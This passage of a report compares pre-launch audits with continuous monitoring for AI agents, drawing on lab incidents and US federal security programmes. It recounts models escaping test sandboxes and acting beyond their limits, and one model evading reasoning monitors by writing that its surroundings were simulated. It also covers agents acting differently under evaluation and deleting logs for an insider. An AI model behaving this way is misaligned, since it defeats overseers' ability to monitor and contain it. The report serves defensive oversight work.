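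In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. It later concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had taken harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had seen no sign of behaviour this severe in its pre-release audits. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

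Anthropic then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. The filters on a publicly released model would have blocked the three incidents from the July report. But another new set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. An alarm on network traffic doesn't depend on what the model writes. If an environment should have no outside connections, any such connection is a reason to stop the run.

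Nolan (2026) reported that both companies had also paused some training, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training and its outside cybersecurity tests, but some high-risk training environments remained closed until people could review them.

### Comparing the cases by step of the cycle

The table treats the Hugging Face case as two failures because different measures would have helped with the message board in May and the escape in July. The last two columns are judgements made in hindsight.

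| Case | Time before detection | What could have helped beforehand | What could have helped later |
|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Up to 8 days | Checking the publisher; fixing the version | Discovery: comparing the code at each update |
| Cursor flaw | No known attack | Tying approval to the exact configuration | Re-checking: asking again after any change |
| OpenAI's first message board | About 2 weeks | Separate credentials; no shared place to write | Risk assessment: stopping the run after the first alerts |
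| OpenAI's second escape | 11 days | Removing the shared package store | Re-checking: attacking the rebuilt store before restarting |
| Anthropic's four incidents | About 3 to 7 months | Testing for an open connection | Monitoring: stopping a run at the first outside connection |

Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's first message board are the clearest cases that better review beforehand would have prevented. In both, the weakness existed from the start, and someone who asked the right question could have found it without special tools. Better review would also have prevented the postmark-mcp incident if the reviewer had checked the publisher. If Postmark itself had published the bad version, that check would have passed, and the defence would have depended on pinning the version or comparing the code.

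Continuous oversight mattered most where an approval had been reasonable at the time. A Cursor user who accepted a harmless configuration had no reason to check it again, so only the software could detect that it had been replaced. OpenAI's rebuilt store is a similar case. Closing the known routes was a sensible repair, but it lasted less than two days.

It is unclear whether either approach would have stopped OpenAI's second escape. Auditors and scanners that look for known flaws can't report an undiscovered one, and live monitoring might have detected the agents only after they had escaped. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from these research environments, which closed that escape route but also took away a service that agents used for legitimate work.

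The UK AI Security Institute reported another doubtful case on 4 August. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a test for an open connection would have found nothing wrong. Stricter limits on the model's targets might have helped, or a monitor that could tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

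People at both companies also dismissed correct warnings. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June despite a warning. At Anthropic, some human reviewers rejected automatic warnings about flawed training environments, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A team that adds scanners may gain little from them unless someone has the time and authority to act on the results.

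### The limits of hindsight

The alert of 27 June looks decisive because of what happened two weeks later, but OpenAI's report doesn't include how many similar alerts its staff handled that month or how many were harmless. If one alert in 200 comes before a serious breach, stopping work after every alert would cause 199 needless interruptions for each breach prevented. That may be worthwhile for a laboratory testing dangerous capabilities, but an online retailer could reasonably decide otherwise for its support desk.

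Prevented incidents go unreported. If a reviewer had rejected postmark-mcp in its first two days, or a scan had led Hugging Face to revoke the 14 exposed credentials in June, nobody would have written about it. A collection of incidents therefore includes failures of both audits and continuous checks but few of their successes, so it can't show which approach fails less often.

Incidents also become public only if someone finds and discloses them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to disclose an earlier case in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki, and confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. The number of known incidents at Anthropic, four, partly reflects how hard the company looked.

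The laboratory cases are also unusual because the tests required the agents to try to break into systems, and the agents ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often the retailer's support agent will misbehave. The lessons about shared credentials, untested isolation and ignored alerts apply more widely because they concern the systems around the agent.

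Records of near misses would make the comparison fairer. For example, Anthropic's review of its internal tests found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used without compromising anything outside. The retailer could log every package it refuses, unused key it revokes and tool call it blocks, noting whether a review before launch or a later check found the problem. It would also have to record how many agents and changes each method examined, because a daily scan has far more chances to find something than a single audit.

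## Government programmes and rules for repeated checking

US federal agencies had to choose between periodic certification and continuous monitoring long before they had AI agents. Their record concerns laptops and servers, but it goes back more than fifteen years, and much of it comes from public auditors, who have no commercial interest in the findings.

### From three-year certification to continuous monitoring

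Under the older approach, specialists tested a computer system's security controls, and a senior official then reviewed the results and formally accepted the remaining risk. The State Department did this every three years for OpenNet, its worldwide unclassified network, according to *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Federal law also required agencies to test their controls at least once a year, but a fault that appeared just after a test could go unnoticed for almost twelve months.

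In September 2011, NIST published SP 800-137, its guidance on continuous monitoring. That month, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, told them to replace the fixed three-year renewal with ongoing authorisation. Under a draft of SP 800-137 that GAO summarised, an organisation decides what to measure and how often, collects and analyses the data, responds to what it finds, and then revises its plan. "Continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so the interval can vary by control. NIST advises prioritising the controls most likely to change. The online retailer would therefore check its refund server's tool list for changes more often than it rereads its refund policy.

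Monitoring gives the official more recent evidence, but NIST didn't intend it to replace the official's decision. The official still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, especially when a weakness can't be fixed soon.

### How iPost scored computers

The State Department had already built its own monitoring system, iPost. Scanning tools checked Windows computers at embassies and offices around the world, and iPost gave each computer points for every weakness, so a higher score meant more risk. It had ten components, including these six:

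| What iPost measured | Points in August 2010 |
|---|---|
| Known software flaw | From nearly 0 for the mildest to 10 for the worst |
| Missing patch | 3, 6, 9 or 10, depending on its importance |
| Out-of-date antivirus file | 6 a day after a six-day grace period |
| Missing or unapproved version of a standard program | 5 each |
| Old user password | 1 for each day beyond 60 |
| Computer missed by vulnerability scans | 5 after 15 days, then 1 more every 7 days |

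iPost added up the points at each site and divided the total by the number of computers, so that an embassy with 50 could be compared with an office that had 2,000. It then gave the site a grade from A to F. If local staff couldn't fix a problem because another unit controlled the software, the department could transfer the points to that unit.

The points didn't always match the danger. A computer with one missing critical patch got 10 points, while one whose antivirus file was ten days past the grace period got about 60. GAO found that the department couldn't show how far it had considered threats, their likelihood or their possible impact when it set the points. For software flaws, the department started from the standard CVSS scores and stretched the scale to widen the gap between serious and minor flaws, but it didn't adjust the scores for its own network.

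Security officials could also increase the weight of a problem that worried them, which encouraged IT managers to work on it, according to FedTech (2012). The scores seem to have been effective as a management tool. In GAO's survey, 31 of 40 respondents looked at iPost at least once a week, and more than half found the letter grades very or moderately helpful for deciding what to fix first. Of the 20 who had changed how they installed patches, 16 said iPost had influenced them. GAO had approached 73 sites, which it did not choose as a representative sample.

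One official told GAO that he fixed weaknesses if his site's grade was below A and did other work if it wasn't. That is a reasonable way to use limited time, but a site with an A could leave known weaknesses unfixed.

### An 89% fall in measured risk

The State Department told GAO that its work on the weaknesses in iPost had reduced measured risk by 89%. FedTech quoted a similar claim, a "factor-of-10 reduction of risk", without the word "measured". GAO agreed that the department was finding and fixing flaws faster than before iPost, so some of the improvement was real. But GAO warned that risk scores could also fall for reasons unrelated to repairs.

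The department transferred points between units, moved responsibility for some overseas computers to domestic offices, and curved scores to make them fairer. Transfers could improve one site's grade but shouldn't change the department's total. Curving is more of a problem for the 89% figure. For example, when the department introduced a scanner that scored flaws differently, it curved the results so that sites wouldn't lose marks. This made scores from before and after the change harder to compare.

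A computer's score could also fall because scans had missed it. After a missed scan, iPost kept the old findings until they were too old to be useful, then deleted them and added penalty points for not reporting. Under the 2010 rules, a computer with 40 points of known flaws could drop to 5 points without anyone repairing it. The penalty for missed scans would then take about eight months to reach 40, although other components might add points in the meantime.

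GAO examined 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010 and found that only 7% had checked every Windows computer at the site. Another 54% had checked between 80% and 99% of them, and 28% had checked less than 40%. The scans missed computers that were switched off, had addresses outside the scanner's range or did not give the scanner access. At six of the sites, iPost also wrongly penalised computers for missing scans because their results arrived late.

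Even the number of computers was uncertain, with iPost reports giving totals from about 84,000 to 121,000. For the same number of points, the average score would be 44% higher with the lower total than with the higher one.

iPost also covered only Windows computers. It left out OpenNet's routers, switches and firewalls, as well as controls such as physical security and the vetting of staff. The department replied that covering every area of security was "impossible and impracticable", as Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011) reported. It was right that a partial programme can be useful, and GAO said it had never asked for complete coverage. GAO's objection was that a score based on part of the network couldn't describe the risk to the whole department.

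A team that scores AI agents could make the same mistakes, in addition to the problems with the formulas. If 100 agents have an average score of 20 and the team discovers another 100 that score 4, the average falls to 12, although no agent has become safer and the team now knows about more risk. The team should report how many agents it checked, how many it couldn't reach and any exceptions it granted. When it changes the formula, it should score the same agents with both versions, so that managers can tell a real improvement from an effect of the new formula.

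Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the score. iPost didn't name the person responsible for each site, and when GAO asked for names, the department's answers were wrong for several sites. Managers were supposed to receive a warning letter if their site's grade was C- or lower for three months in a row. Over one year, 62 of 483 sites received at least one letter. Another six sites should have received one, and 33 of the 62 should have received more. Nextgov reported that the department rejected GAO's advice to name the responsible people in iPost.

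### Inventory errors in the federal monitoring programme

The Department of Homeland Security began a similar programme for federal civilian agencies in 2012, called Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). Its tools list the hardware and software on an agency's network and compare their settings with approved ones. The results go to a dashboard at the agency and another for the whole government. In 2020, the department estimated that the programme would cost $10.9 billion through 2031.

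GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) examined the programme at the Federal Aviation Administration, the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. The tools didn't count hardware accurately at any of the three. At one agency, they gave about 40% of the hardware at least two identifiers, which created duplicate entries. If each identifier produced a separate entry, 1,000 devices would have appeared as at least 1,400. Three agencies can't represent the whole government, but GAO chose them because they were well advanced in acquiring the tools, so a late start doesn't explain the errors.

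This was partly because the contractors who installed the tools hadn't always configured them to give each device a unique identifier. Agents are likely to be harder to count than laptops, which have serial numbers.

The problems took years to fix. According to GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025), the Indian Health Service was still documenting its hardware inventory in May 2025, nearly five years after the earlier audit. The Department of Homeland Security and the other two agencies had carried out all of GAO's recommendations.

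For the 2025 audit, GAO surveyed 23 agencies and concluded that CDM had met two of its four goals: reducing agencies' exposure to known weaknesses and improving their response to incidents. Officials at 22 agencies said CDM had helped reduce their exposure, and officials at 14 said it had improved their incident response. GAO based its conclusions on the tools and services the programme had provided and on officials' opinions, so they are weaker evidence than a count of prevented breaches would be.

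CDM had only partly met its other two goals, which were to give the government a clear view of its security and to simplify agencies' reports. Officials at 21 agencies said they hadn't fully put in place the parts of CDM that cover network security and data protection. Four agencies said the programme had helped automate their reports, but seven said errors in the data were forcing them to make corrections by hand.

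OMB requires agencies to report at least 90% of government-furnished equipment through CDM. An agency can't calculate that percentage reliably if its inventory has missing or duplicate devices. Even with an accurate count, an agency with 100,000 devices could leave out 10,000 and still comply.

In October 2022, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs CDM, issued Binding Operational Directive 23-01. From April 2023, it required federal civilian agencies to search their networks for devices automatically every seven days and, every 14 days, to start a vulnerability scan of all the devices they had found. Fixed intervals make it easy to tell whether an agency has missed a scan, but a scan that starts on time may still reach only some of the devices. iPost also had a weekly schedule, but few of the scans GAO examined were complete.

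The directive concerns devices with network addresses, so a search that complies with it should find a laptop where a developer runs a shadow agent, but it doesn't have to find the agent itself.

### Official advice on agents

The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners published on 1 May 2026 applies many of the same ideas to agents. It recommends that organisations keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and give every agent its own cryptographic identity. Agents that share a key are hard to tell apart in a log, and revoking access for one cuts off the others.

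The six agencies also want systems to check an agent's permissions at every request, because a permission that was right when the agent started may be wrong an hour later. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. If one agent passes authority to another, that authority should expire, and there should be a record of who granted it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to log every change of identity or privilege and audit the logs regularly for drift.

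On monitoring, they recommend recording an agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls, reasoning and use of memory. Software should compare the agent's current goals with the approved ones before the agent acts. Separate monitoring systems should check the agent's reports against system logs that the agent cannot alter.

In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security patches has permission to change files across the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent does both, destroying evidence that investigators might need. The agencies therefore advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

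The agencies acknowledge that monitoring has limits. Agents can act faster than people can follow, and their logs may be long, repetitive and hard to search. But the agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, which is a reason to monitor them in normal use even if they passed every test before launch. Monitoring alone cannot stop an agent from doing damage, and a July follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate suggests also having a way to interrupt or halt it.

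The agencies recommend deploying agents with narrow access and close supervision at first, then adding access and autonomy in stages. The retailer's support agent might spend its first month drafting replies for staff to send. If it did well, the retailer could let it look up orders, and later propose refunds. If it began to make mistakes, the retailer would remove the latest permission. Like an audit, each stage would let reviewers refuse to give the agent more access, but they could also examine its record on real tickets.

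The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out the support agent, which can see every customer's name and address. But the guidance also describes having several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, so the agencies presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

Unlike CISA's directive, the guidance sets no intervals. The agencies recommend checks "periodically" or "regularly", which allows for differences between agents but would also let a company claim to follow the guidance by checking once a year. They report no trial of their recommendations and say that current methods of evaluating agents can miss critical problems, so their advice is best understood as the judgement of experienced defenders.

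NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage, and its draft on agent identity is still open for comment. Koch (2026) says in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* that NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative treats secure agents that can work together as a priority for standards. The existing duty to test a federal computer system's controls at least once a year covers any agent that runs on that system.

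### Combining scans with human testing

*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises customers to scan an agent automatically at every deployment and on a schedule, and to have people red-team it at regular intervals. It warns that a common mistake is to red-team an agent only at its initial deployment, because new attacks appear later.

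Deployment scans and scheduled scans cover different changes. If the retailer releases a new version of the support agent, the deployment starts a scan. If the payment company adds a tool to its refund server, the retailer deploys nothing, so only the scheduled scan could find the new tool.

Human testers look for attacks that automated tests don't include, such as ways to get a refund without staff approval. AWS recommends writing down each attack, how the defenders should detect it and what counts as success. The attackers and defenders then go through the results together and update the agent's defences and alarms. AWS also advises tracking each finding until someone has fixed it, and measuring the quality of the agent's work before and after each exercise.

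AWS tells customers to test riskier agents more often but, like the six agencies, gives no fixed interval. It recommends its own products for running automated attacks and measuring quality, but offers no data on how many problems they find together. The retailer could follow most of the advice with other tools.

### Legal duties and outside review

The EU AI Act makes repeated checking a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout a system's life, with regular reviews and updates. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release. The system must also undergo a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, before release and again after any substantial modification.

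Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These duties depend on what a system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but the retailer's support agent probably wouldn't be.

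Other measures bring outsiders into the companies that develop the most advanced models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within the company. An embedded evaluator with access to OpenAI's alerts might have noticed the one on 27 June at the time, whereas researchers investigated the Hugging Face breach only afterwards. The evaluator would also have needed enough independence to object when staff let the test continue.

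| Text | Whom it concerns | How often to check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal information security law | US federal agencies | At least once a year | Binding |
| Directive 23-01 | US federal civilian agencies | Discovery every 7 days, scans every 14 | Binding |
| SP 800-137 | US federal agencies | The organisation decides | Guidance |
| EU AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Throughout the system's life | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
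| Illinois SB 315 | AI developers | Once a year from 2028 | State legislation |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Ongoing presence | Voluntary pledge |
| Six-agency guidance | Any organisation that builds or uses agents | "Periodically" or "regularly" | Advice |
| AWS's guidance | AWS customers | At each deployment and on a schedule | Advice |

The most precise intervals for repeated checks apply to federal computers, and the most detailed instructions for agents are voluntary. None of the binding texts in the table would require the retailer to search its own network for unlisted agents. Voluntary guidance can become an obligation if a customer, an insurer or a government buyer writes it into a contract. The retailer should then ask for the contract to state a definite interval and define a completed check, since "regular monitoring" specifies neither.
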